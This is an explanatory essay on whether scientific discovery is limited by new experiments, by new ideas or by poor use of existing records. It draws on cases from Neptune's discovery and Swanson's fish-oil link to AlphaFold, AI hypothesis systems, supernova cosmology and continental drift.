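# Whether scientific discovery is held back by a lack of new experiments or by poor use of existing data

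## What the question asks

Scientists make discoveries using existing data, proposed explanations for that data, and new observations. People have long disputed which of these is in shortest supply, and the dispute has become practical now that AI systems can read papers and propose hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them. The discovery of Neptune in 1846 drew on all three, and historians can say fairly precisely who supplied each one and when.

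### The discovery of Neptune

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers searched older star catalogues and found that several observers had already recorded the planet as a star. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, counts 17 such sightings, the earliest from 1690. Uranus takes 84 years to circle the Sun, so these sightings extended the record of its positions to more than a full orbit.

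When Alexis Bouvard published tables of Uranus's motion in 1821, no single orbit fitted both the old and the new observations. Bouvard suspected the old observers of carelessness. But Uranus soon strayed from his own predictions, which the old observers' errors could not explain. The gap between the predicted and observed positions almost closed around 1830, but by the 1840s it was larger than ever. Even then it was only of the order of 50 to 100 arcseconds, or at most about a twentieth of the apparent width of the Moon.

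Astronomers had several possible explanations: a comet had struck Uranus around 1781, a thin medium was slowing it, it had a massive moon, or gravity worked differently so far from the Sun. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, the leading German astronomer of the day, spent part of 1823 on a version of the last idea. *That star is not on the map* (Krajnović, 2021) recounts this work from Bessel's unpublished manuscripts. Bessel supposed that Saturn might pull on Uranus as if it had one mass and on the Sun as if it had another. He calculated that Saturn's pull on Uranus corresponded to a mass 1/2427.7 of the Sun's. This conflicted with what astronomers already knew of Saturn's effect on Jupiter, and he dropped the theory.

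Another possibility was an unseen planet. Urbain Le Verrier took up the problem in Paris in the summer of 1845. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) follows his work through the proceedings of the Academy of Sciences. Le Verrier first recomputed the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus. This narrowed the gap between the planet's predicted and observed positions, but the remainder was still far too large to be observational error. He then reworked the old sightings, selected 262 modern ones to use alongside them, and argued against the rival explanations one at a time, keeping a change in the law of gravity as a last resort.

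Astronomers knew how to calculate a planet's effect on its neighbours, but Le Verrier still had to work backwards from the effect to the planet. *Towards Strong AI* (2024) describes this as an inverse problem in the modern sense. A planet's pull depends on its mass divided by the square of its distance, so a heavy planet far away and a lighter one closer in can disturb Uranus in much the same way. To get past this, Le Verrier began by assuming that the planet was about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. He took this distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets with no theory behind it. His calculations fill about 1,300 manuscript pages, apparently all in his own hand.

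On 31 August 1846 Le Verrier gave the Academy an orbit, a mass and a position for the planet. On 18 September he wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, asking him to search for it. The letter arrived on the 23rd, and that night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, looked for an object with a visible disc and found none. D'Arrest then suggested using a new star chart. Galle read out the positions of stars from the telescope and d'Arrest checked them off, until they came to one that wasn't on the chart. By the next night it had moved. It lay 52 arcminutes, just under one degree, from where Le Verrier had predicted.

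### Three inputs, and what a bottleneck is

The recorded positions of Uranus were existing data. The unseen planet was a conjecture, meaning a proposed explanation that goes beyond the data that prompted it, and Le Verrier calculated where to look for it. That night in Berlin, astronomers made a new observation, meaning they obtained information about the world that no existing record contained. None of this was an experiment in the strict sense, since an experimenter deliberately changes something and records what follows, and astronomers could not do that to a planet.

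The boundary between gathering new data and using existing data is less firm than the labels suggest. The Berlin chart took years of observing to produce, but by 1846 it was existing data. James Challis, who was searching for the planet from Cambridge that summer, recorded Neptune on 4 August and again on 12 August, weeks before Galle looked. To test his method, he compared the two nights' lists of stars, but he stopped at number 39, satisfied with the method. Neptune was number 49, so he needed only to compare ten more lines, with no further observation.

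A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed discovery most while the other inputs stay as they are. Experiments or observations can be necessary in a field without being its bottleneck. Le Verrier's planet would have stayed a prediction without a look through a telescope, but the look took part of one night and the calculation took about a year. A second telescope would not have helped Le Verrier in the spring of 1846. A willing observer in early September would have saved him weeks, and an assistant with the patience to finish Challis's list would have found the planet in August. Calculation was also not the only source of delay before 1845, because Le Verrier relied on positions of Uranus that observers had gathered since Bouvard's tables came out. The bottleneck can therefore change during a single discovery.

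Economists have a way of making this exact. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it, and they write the productivity of science as a product of four terms, one for each stage:

ω = α · β · γ · δ

If research output is the product of its inputs, a 10% increase in any input raises output by 10%, so the next unit of effort should go to whichever input is easiest to improve. If research instead moves only as fast as its slowest stage, improving any other stage has no effect. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how far one input can substitute for another, or, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts it, on how complementary the inputs are. Agrawal and colleagues cite a calculation by the economist Chad Jones in which cognitive labour accounts for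 roughly a third of the economy's output. If the other tasks are strong complements to it, even unlimited automation of that third would raise output by only half.

The economist Benjamin Jones quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommends asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The same question applies to data and experiments.

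### What counts as the record, and what counts as a discovery

The existing record is everything that people have already written down or measured. It consists of published text and stored measurements, which are the raw or processed data in archives and databases. Most of these measurements never appear in the text of any paper. The case of Neptune shows the difference. After the planet's discovery, the American astronomer Sears Cook Walker looked for earlier sightings and found a suspicious star in a published French catalogue. The observatory's original records contained two observations of it, from 8 and 10 May 1795, which the observers had marked as doubtful because the star seemed to move. The star was Neptune, but the published catalogue did not show its motion.

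Modern publishing widens the gap. *Scaling Science* (2026) blames publication delays, selective reporting and the narrative style of papers for keeping experimental evidence from AI systems that could use it. Much of the missing evidence comes from failed experiments. The forum post *Who's Working On It?* goes further and asks for sensor logs of physical projects going wrong, arguing that a clean table of results leaves out everything the experimenters had to repair first. The claim that the answer to a problem is "in the data" therefore leaves open which data are meant and whether anyone outside one laboratory can read them.

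"Discovery" can also mean finding a hypothesis, confirming it, or having it accepted. In Neptune's case, Le Verrier had the hypothesis by June 1846, when he told the Academy where the planet should be to within about ten degrees. Galle and d'Arrest confirmed it in September. Acceptance was less straightforward because Neptune's real orbit was well inside the predicted one, at 30 times the Earth's distance from the Sun instead of 36. Benjamin Peirce of Harvard called the discovery a "happy accident" and argued that the planet in the telescope was not the one disturbing Uranus. He gave up that claim only after working out Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon. Krajnović explains that the predicted orbit was elongated and ran close to the real one in those particular years, so the predicted direction was right even though the orbit as a whole was wrong.

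A recent case from microbiology shows more clearly the difference between finding a hypothesis and confirming it. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance, and had not yet published the answer. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI system from Google. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), it returned five ranked hypotheses within two days, and the top one matched the team's result, that some of the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to jump between host species. This is good evidence that AI can shorten the search for a hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether AI can shorten the work of confirming one, because Penadés already knew the answer from years of experiments. Without them, he would still have had to test the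 hypotheses to learn whether any was right.

Getting results accepted can be the slowest step in research, even when no laboratory is needed. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. DeBardeleben (2026) observes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that the limiting work is now to formalise and review such results and absorb them into mathematics.

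### Latent answers and weak supervisors

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* (2025) gives an estimate of about 10 trillion tokens for the text of the internet. The model retains facts and patterns of reasoning to the extent that they help it predict text, without anyone specifying which facts to keep.

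A latent answer is one that the existing record implies but does not state. Neptune's place in the sky was nearly a latent answer when Le Verrier began work, because the positions of Uranus and Newton's law together pointed to within a degree of it. But Le Verrier put Neptune's average distance from the Sun between 35.04 and 37.90 times the Earth's, and the true figure is well outside that range. What the record implies also depends on the theory used to interpret it. The positions of Uranus pointed to a planet only for someone who kept Newton's law, and the same reasoning later led Le Verrier from irregularities in Mercury's orbit to a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist.

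If a model does contain an answer that no person knows, someone still has to get it out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built a small-scale version of that problem at OpenAI. They trained a weak model on correct answers to some task and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model on those flawed labels. For comparison they trained the same strong model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

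(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student closes half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would close none of it.

The students outperformed their supervisors. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, the much stronger GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80 percent when the researchers also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions. On the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. Burns and colleagues explain the gains by saying that the supervisor only has to elicit what the strong model already learned in pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) later proved that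 this can happen in a simplified two-layer network. Real supervisors may be harder to learn from because their errors are often systematic, a problem that *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines.

The dispute about discovery bears on the supervision of AI. Suppose people want a model to do research that no human can do or check. If existing text implies the answers, the model may already contain them, and a weak supervisor might only need to elicit them. That may be harder than in these experiments, where the strong model's pretraining text may have included the answers. If the answers depend on observations nobody has made, the model cannot contain them, as DeBardeleben writes, and no method of supervision will elicit them.

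### The three views

Some people hold that many discoveries could be made by combining results already on record. According to *Scaling Science*, one reason such discoveries are missed is that the researchers who could see the value of a published finding may overlook it.

Others think discovery is limited by a lack of new observations and tests. Periodic Labs, a company building automated laboratories, took this view in a launch statement, saying that "intelligence is necessary, but not sufficient" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab*, 2025).

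A third group holds that science is short of new explanations, and that neither wider reading nor more measurement will produce them on its own. To this group, a discovery is what *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) calls new mechanistic understanding, an account of how something works.

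## The view that many discoveries are waiting in existing records

Don Swanson, a physicist who became a professor in the University of Chicago's library school, gave this view its best-known form in the 1980s. He complained that scientists look for new knowledge only in the physical world and treat the literature as a store of finished work. He saw it instead as "a vast mosaic of undiscovered connections" (quoted in Bekhuis, 2006, *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*). He called these connections undiscovered public knowledge, meaning conclusions that follow from published papers that nobody has read together.

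Nobody can read everything, so researchers divide into specialties, and a specialty that grows too large to follow divides again. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) point out in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that the number of specialties therefore rises while each stays about the same size. The number of possible pairs of specialties rises much faster, from 4,950 for a hundred specialties to 499,500 for a thousand, and nobody has the job of reading across most of those pairs. Since the human body isn't divided the way medical journals are, Swanson expected many real connections between specialties to go unnoticed.

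Some undiscovered knowledge is simpler than this. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues give the examples of papers that no living person has read, and hypotheses raised in one paper and tested by chance in another without anyone noticing. They also mention case reports, in which several doctors may each describe one odd patient, and only someone who collects the reports can see a pattern.

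### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson's first example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood stops flowing to the fingers in the cold or under emotional stress. His method starts with the papers on a problem, literature C, and looks in them for an intermediate condition, B. In this case, a few papers reported that Raynaud's patients had unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red cells. The searcher then looks for papers that deal with B and never mention C. *EpiphaNet* recounts how this led Swanson to a literature on diet, literature A, which reported that fish oil lowers the viscosity of blood and makes red cells more flexible. If A changes B, and B matters to C, then A might help with C.

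The searcher must also check that nobody has already joined A to C. Swanson did this with the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which. In an essay, the index's founder, Eugene Garfield, explains that two literatures count as isolated if neither cites the other and no third paper cites both (Clarivate, 1994). Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil and blood with 34 on blood and Raynaud's and found no existing link between the two subjects. Anyone who read all 59 articles could have drawn the conclusion, but nothing in print showed that anyone had.

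Swanson probably came across the fish-oil connection by accident and worked out the method afterwards. Aamot (2014), in *Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science*, reports that Swanson and Smalheiser later said so themselves.

A clinical trial followed within two years. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was taking which. At the start and after 6, 12 and 17 weeks, the investigators measured blood pressure and blood flow in the patients' fingers, in air and in water baths as cold as 10°C, and timed how long the flow took to stop. Everyone took olive oil for the last five weeks.

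In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes at six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, benefited. Among them, five of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test at the six- or 12-week visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented the trial as support for the method. He quoted an early conference report, which described Raynaud's patients in general and did not yet include the restriction to the primary form. The trial does support the method, but only modestly, because chance could easily change a comparison of five patients with one. DiGiacomo and colleagues also had a separate reason for trying fish oil, which was its effect on how blood vessels respond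 to a loss of blood supply. They may already have been close to the idea, in which case Swanson's reading saved little time.

The second example has more evidence behind it. In 1988 Swanson listed eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One is that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity across the surface of the brain that researchers suspected plays a part in migraine. Another is that epilepsy is associated with migraine, and scientists use magnesium-deficient animals as models of epilepsy. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than 12 research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took supplements. The reports of improvement matter more, because low magnesium alone would not show that the shortage causes the headaches.

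### Too many links

Critics reply that such chains are easy to find. Almost any two medical terms connect through a third, and Smalheiser and colleagues themselves call the number of possible chains astronomical. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, ranked everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's by the number of intermediate terms linking the two. Fish oil, Swanson's candidate, came 1,025th, so a researcher working down the list would have had to consider more than a thousand others first. Magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. A more refined statistical measure moved both further down.

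Swanson brought a patient's knowledge to his reading. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that he had Raynaud's syndrome and frequent migraines, and it concludes that his method is better at gathering evidence for a hunch than at producing one.

Most of the links that a program proposes also go unconfirmed. Aamot describes a test in which Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt split the medical database MEDLINE at a cutoff date, had several methods propose links from the earlier part, and looked for them in the later part. The most precise method was right in 8.8 percent of its suggestions, or about one in 11. The most thorough recovered 88 percent of the later links, but only about one in 44 of its suggestions was right. The true success rate could be lower, because a suggestion counted as right if its two terms merely appeared together in some later document. It could also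 be higher, because a sound link that nobody had yet studied counted as wrong.

Crude software is part of the problem. Arrowsmith, Swanson and Smalheiser's program, lists the words that two sets of titles share, excluding about 5,000 words that are too general to be useful. A later system did well at rediscovering the link between migraine and magnesium partly because it read "mg", for milligram, as magnesium. Software that reads text more accurately can fix mistakes like these.

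A chain of published findings can lead to a false conclusion even when every link is true. Swanson and Smalheiser met this problem with indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug. Clinical evidence suggested that it might protect people against Alzheimer's disease, while an indirect chain suggested that it might make patients' thinking worse. Because a drug acts on the body in many ways at once, a chain through one of them cannot show the net effect. Swanson and Smalheiser also looked for mechanisms to explain why women who took oestrogen seemed to develop Alzheimer's less often. That published association was itself a poor guide to what the treatment would do. In 2003 the Women's Health Initiative Memory Study, a randomised trial in about 4,500 women aged 65 and over, found that oestrogen combined with a progestin roughly doubled the risk of dementia.

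Swanson and Smalheiser used these chains to draw attention to connections worth investigating, not to prove them, and at least two of the connections were worth investigating. But every suggestion still needs a trial, which costs far more than the reading. Smalheiser and colleagues add that the more surprising a hypothesis is, the less likely it is to be true. For example, if one steroid helps patients with COVID-19, a similar steroid probably will too, but researchers could think of that without a computer.

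By their count, the main groups in the field had published roughly 25 specific hypotheses since 1986. That is a small number if the literature contains as many undiscovered connections as Swanson thought. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) likewise found few discoveries that had reached a clinical trial or an approved drug. Two explanations are consistent with Swanson's view, though neither shows that the missing discoveries exist. Working scientists have hardly used these tools, and a company with a method that worked would do better to patent the drugs than to publish the method.

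### Archives of measurements

Stored measurements support this view more strongly, because an archive can sometimes provide the data to test an idea as well as suggest it. An instrument usually records more than the people who requested the observation were looking for. The old sightings of Uranus and Neptune were an early example, and modern telescopes collect such data on purpose. The Hubble Space Telescope's observations become public after a limited period. In recent years, more than half of the papers based on Hubble data have used this archive for some or all of their data. The telescope's observing time produces roughly twice as much science as it would if only the team that requested each observation used it. Astronomers still apply for several times more observing time than Hubble can give, so the archive does not answer all their questions.

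Researchers have found new planets by reanalysing data from the Kepler telescope. From 2009 to 2013, the telescope monitored about 150,000 stars for the slight, regular dimming that occurs when a planet crosses in front of its star. In 2017 Christopher Shallue of Google and the astronomer Andrew Vanderburg trained a neural network on about 15,000 Kepler signals that people had labelled as planets or false alarms. They applied it to 670 stars with known planets, looking for signals too weak for earlier searches, and found two new planets. One of them, Kepler-90i, brought the number of known planets around its star to eight, the same as the Sun.

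Kepler-90i orbits its star every 14.4 days, so four years of data cover about a hundred crossings, which can be checked against one another. In 2021 a NASA team used a program called ExoMiner to confirm 301 planets at once from existing data. All of them were already on lists of candidates. Swanson could not check his hypothesis this way, because he had no archive of Raynaud's patients who had happened to take fish oil.

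### Two readings of AlphaFold

People who think existing data are underused often cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is easy, but finding the shape by experiment, for instance by growing a crystal of the protein and scattering X-rays off it, can take months or years.

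AlphaFold first compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network, trained on proteins whose shapes experimenters had already found, combines such clues into a three-dimensional structure. At an international prediction contest in 2020, AlphaFold scored a median of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

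On one reading, better analysis solved the problem. Dozens of other groups had access to the same public structures and sequences. On the contest's hardest proteins, DeepMind's median score rose from about 60 in 2018 to 87 in 2020, while the public collection of structures grew by less than a fifth. The improvement came mostly from the design of the program.

The other interpretation credits the experimenters. The Protein Data Bank, where researchers deposit the structures they find, opened in 1971 with seven entries and held about 170,000 by 2020. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, the laboratory work behind them cost about $17 billion. The contest also depended on new experiments, because its organisers test entrants on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released.

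A later experiment helps to decide between these two readings. Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere rebuilt AlphaFold under the name OpenFold and retrained it on random samples of the known protein structures. With about 10,000 protein chains, it came close to the accuracy it reached with the full set. The Protein Data Bank passed 10,000 structures around the turn of the century. This suggests that a lack of structures had stopped being the main obstacle well before 2020, although it doesn't show that someone could have built AlphaFold in 2000, since OpenFold also used sequence databases and computer chips that did not exist then. Both readings are therefore right, but about different decades, because experiments limited progress first and analysis limited it later.

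Unlike researchers in most fields, structural biologists deposit their results in one place and in one format, and a contest publicly measures how well each method works. Programs that learn from examples need a shared archive, a standard format and a public test, but most of the stored measurements in biology have none of these.

### AI systems that search the record

The older programs counted words, but language models can follow an argument, so they should be better at telling a real connection from a coincidental overlap in vocabulary. The best-known case is Google's Co-Scientist, which in two days reached the hypothesis that José Penadés's laboratory had spent years establishing.

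Much of that answer was already in print. The DNA elements that Penadés studies build protein shells to travel in, but these shells lack the tails needed to get the DNA into a cell. In 2023 his group published a paper showing that the elements take tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist had this paper to work from. At the time the researchers assumed that an element could use only the tails of a virus infecting the same cell. They later found that the shells also pick up tails outside the cell, from viruses that infect other species, which lets the elements reach new hosts. *New Scientist* reported the role of the 2023 paper in March 2025, and Penadés told the magazine that the parts of the answer had all been published separately.

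Co-Scientist therefore had to take one step beyond a published finding. That step was valuable because an assumption had held the specialists back for years. The case closely fits Swanson's description because the parts were public but needed someone without that assumption to put them together.

In November 2025 the company Edison Scientific released Kosmos, a system that analyses existing data. The user supplies a dataset and an open-ended goal. For up to 12 hours the system alternates between analysing the data and reading papers, basing each step on earlier results. An average run reads about 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code. Its developers report seven findings in fields that include neuroscience and materials science, of which three matched results that human researchers had already reached but Kosmos had not seen, and four were new.

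The developers also asked independent scientists to check 102 statements from Kosmos's reports, and the scientists found 79 percent accurate. The figure was about 86 percent for statements that came directly from data analysis but only 58 percent for those that interpreted the results. Kosmos is thus least reliable at interpretation, the step that turns an analysis into a discovery, and users who cannot tell which interpretations are right have to test them all.

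The clearest successes are in medicine, mostly in drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. These drugs have already passed safety tests, so a good idea can reach patients quickly. In late January 2020 the company BenevolentAI used a database of relationships drawn from the literature to look for drugs that might hinder the new coronavirus and reduce the inflammation it causes. Elicit recounts that within two days BenevolentAI's researchers had narrowed 378 candidates to six and chosen baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug. American regulators authorised it for emergency use that November.

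Elicit describes the benefit as large, but the benefit in trials was more modest. In the first trial, of 1,033 patients, those who received baricitinib alongside an antiviral drug recovered in a median of seven days instead of eight. A British trial of 8,156 patients found that baricitinib cut deaths within 28 days from 14 percent to 12 percent. An effect of that size saves many lives in a pandemic, but it is far too small for anyone to have inferred from the literature, and measuring it took thousands of patients.

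Language models have since produced drug ideas, though so far mainly in systems that are quick to test. A team led from the University of Cambridge asked GPT-4 for combinations of drugs not normally used against cancer that might together kill breast-cancer cells. Of the 12 combinations tested, three did better than the combinations the team had chosen for comparison. The team then gave GPT-4 these results and asked for more combinations, and three of the next four showed some joint effect. Sixteen tests are too few to establish a trend, but if the improvement was real, it came from the 12 new experimental results rather than from further reading of the literature.

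In history, as with Kepler's planets, the confirming evidence may already exist in another archive. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes an anonymous sketchbook, bought by Yale University in 2020, that records an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Mark Humphries, a Canadian historian, had spent many hours since 2022 trying to find out who drew it. In the autumn of 2026 he gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, expecting it to fail, and it produced a candidate in 22 minutes.

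Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) summarises how the model identified the author. The diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, mentions that a Viscount de Chabot left for the interior on 6 June 1808. This fitted the sketchbook's drawing of the falls at present-day Ottawa, dated 8 June. The model then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis mentioning a diary of Chabot's journey, preserved on microfilm, and predicted that this second diary would settle who the author was.

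Humphries ordered copies, and the handwriting, dates and places matched the captions in the sketchbook. In the entry for 18 June, Chabot reports arriving at Fort St. Joseph and making a sketch, and describes the view of the fort that appears in the book. Yale has not changed its catalogue, and the historian who set the task made the judgement, but the match is strong evidence by the usual standards of attribution. The diary, about 162 pages long, is also a find for historians of the fur trade.

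When Humphries gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, it also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but it did not find the diary. Without the diary, Humphries would have had a plausible name and no way to confirm it. The diary was part of the existing record, but it was on microfilm, so no model could read it and a person had to go and get it.

A cipher printed by the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart is a purer case, because the whole record fits on one page and missing data cannot explain why it went unsolved for some 370 years. It consists of two lines of 32 numbers. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that the model solved it within a day. Jaff calls the solution embarrassing for humans in hindsight.

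### Patel's question

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic why language models, which had memorised nearly everything people have written, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with such a memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* repeats the challenge along with the blogger's quip from 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." The blogger later became less sure.

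The question is serious for anyone who believes in undiscovered public knowledge. If the literature is full of unnoticed connections, someone who reads all of it should keep finding them.

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that language models lack two abilities that human researchers have. The models do not learn from their own work, because their training ends before people use them. They also work only when someone gives them a task, whereas people keep thinking about old material in the shower or in bed. Gwern proposed a program to imitate this background thinking. It would pick two facts at random, use one model to look for a connection and a second to judge whether the result was interesting, and store the good results as material for further pairs.

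The obstacle is cost, because a million facts make about 500 billion pairs and nearly all of them are worthless. The program can't safely skip the unlikely ones, since the most valuable connections may be among them. Gwern guessed that this background thinking might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use, and few customers would pay that much for an occasional insight. On this account, models had missed existing connections because nobody was paying for the search.

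Swanson's experience suggests that Patel expected too much of people as well. Swanson found his first connection by accident and his second after reading hundreds of papers about a condition he had himself. Someone with a good memory can know both halves of a connection without knowing which two of a million facts to compare.

In October 2025 Elicit still saw no surge of breakthroughs. Patel's question, taken literally, has since become out of date. The identification of Chabot linked a library's sketchbook to a trader's diary and a footnote in a thesis, which is the kind of connection Patel had in mind, and AI systems have also proved famous conjectures in mathematics. These results fit the blogger's quip better than Gwern's theory. The models succeeded when somebody asked them a definite question and let them work on it, and Humphries's model searched through sources instead of relying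 on what it had memorised. These cases don't test Gwern's claim, which is about connections that nobody would think to ask about, because a person chose the question in each one.

The answer is less complete for Patel's own example, a medical cure. The suggestion of baricitinib came from a system that predates today's language models, and newer suggestions have mostly been tested on cells in a dish. But even if a model proposed a good treatment in 2025, there would be little evidence yet that it works, because a trial in patients usually takes years. The shortage of cures is therefore weak evidence that the models lack good ideas and better evidence that testing is slow.

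## The view that discovery needs new observations and tests

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a clever enough mind could skip the testing. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears in February 2045, and argues that "not much" would happen the next day. Some futurists expected such an AI to work out within hours how artificial proteins fold, order a few by mail, and use them to build tiny machines. Kelly argues that the AI could read every paper on ageing and still not know how a cell ages, because nobody has run the experiments that would show it. Those experiments take days, months or years, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster. Kelly accepts that AI will speed science up, and expects it to ask questions that no human would.

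People who hold this view give four main reasons. First, records contain only what somebody chose to measure. Second, they leave out most failures and much practical know-how. Third, complex systems such as the human body are still too hard to predict from existing records. Fourth, a good investigator chooses each test after seeing the result of the last, which is impossible with a finished dataset.

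### What nobody chose to measure

Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei doubts that being superintelligent would help them much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Cosmologists were in a similar position until 1998. They knew that the universe was expanding and expected gravity to be slowing the expansion down. To check, they needed the distances of very remote objects. Astronomers can work out the true brightness of a type Ia supernova, a kind of exploding star, from how quickly it fades, and they can estimate its distance by comparing that with how bright it looks. But a typical galaxy produces one only every few centuries, and it fades within weeks. In the late 1980s a Danish team searched for two years and found only one distant type Ia supernova, which was already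 past its peak.

Saul Perlmutter's team in California learned to find distant supernovae in batches. The astronomers photographed thousands of galaxies just after a new moon, photographed them again about three weeks later, and had a computer subtract one set of images from the other. Any new point of light might be a supernova. The method was reliable enough for the team to book large telescopes in advance to study whatever it found. By 1998 the team had measured 42 distant supernovae, and a rival team led by Brian Schmidt had measured 16. Schmidt's team found that its supernovae were 10 to 15 percent further away than they would be in a universe with little matter to slow its expansion. Both teams concluded that the expansion was speeding up.

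Astronomers could not have obtained this result from older archives. The light from each supernova reached Earth for only a few weeks, and they had to observe it with a large telescope during that time.

The best reply is that existing data had already suggested the answer. In 1995 two pairs of cosmologists, Lawrence Krauss with Michael Turner and Jeremiah Ostriker with Paul Steinhardt, argued that empty space probably contains energy that pushes the universe apart. They relied on published measurements, such as the ages of old stars and the way galaxies cluster. They were right, but their colleagues did not yet have strong grounds to believe them. Even Perlmutter's first seven supernovae, published in 1997, suggested that the universe's expansion was slowing down, and it took dozens more to reverse that result.

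Even in a field with plenty of measurements, people's habits affect what they measure. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, examined a family of crystals that chemists grow from metal oxides and amines (organic molecules containing nitrogen). Published crystal structures included 415 amines, but the most popular 17 percent appeared in 79 percent of the structures.

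Chemists might have had good reasons for preferring certain amines. To test this, the researchers took 55 amines, some popular, some rarely used and some absent from the database. All were easy to buy, at similar prices. They ran 548 experiments, about ten for each amine, choosing the quantities and acidity at random. The popular amines did no better than the others. Of the 27 popular ones, 17 produced a good crystal at least once, as did 21 of the 28 others.

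Jia and colleagues then trained one model on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 of the random ones. On 110 new reactions, the model trained on human choices was right 69 percent of the time and the other 79 percent. Their predictions differed for 23 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours the random data, because the researchers also chose the test reactions at random. Still, training on the larger set of existing data led the model to predict failure too often under conditions that chemists had seldom tried.

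The Hubble archive and the early sightings of Neptune partly counter this argument for new observations, because a telescope records everything in its field of view, including objects that nobody was looking for. The argument is stronger in the laboratory than in astronomy, because chemists get data only on the reactions they choose to run.

### Continental drift

In 1911 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener came across a paper in a university library that listed fossils common to Brazil and Africa. He began to collect similar evidence from the published work of geologists and biologists, a method very close to the one Swanson used 70 years later. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small freshwater reptile, occur only in southern Africa and South America. Glaciers had left their marks in India and other countries that are now hot. Rock formations on one side of the Atlantic matched formations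 on the other. Wegener concluded that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart, and he published a book about it in 1915.

Most geologists in Europe and North America rejected the theory, and some of their reasons were good. Nobody knew of a force that could move a continent, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak. Animals might have crossed between continents on land bridges that later sank. Wegener's direct evidence of movement was also wrong. He compared longitudes measured by successive expeditions and concluded that Greenland was moving away from Europe by many metres a year, but the true speed is a couple of centimetres a year.

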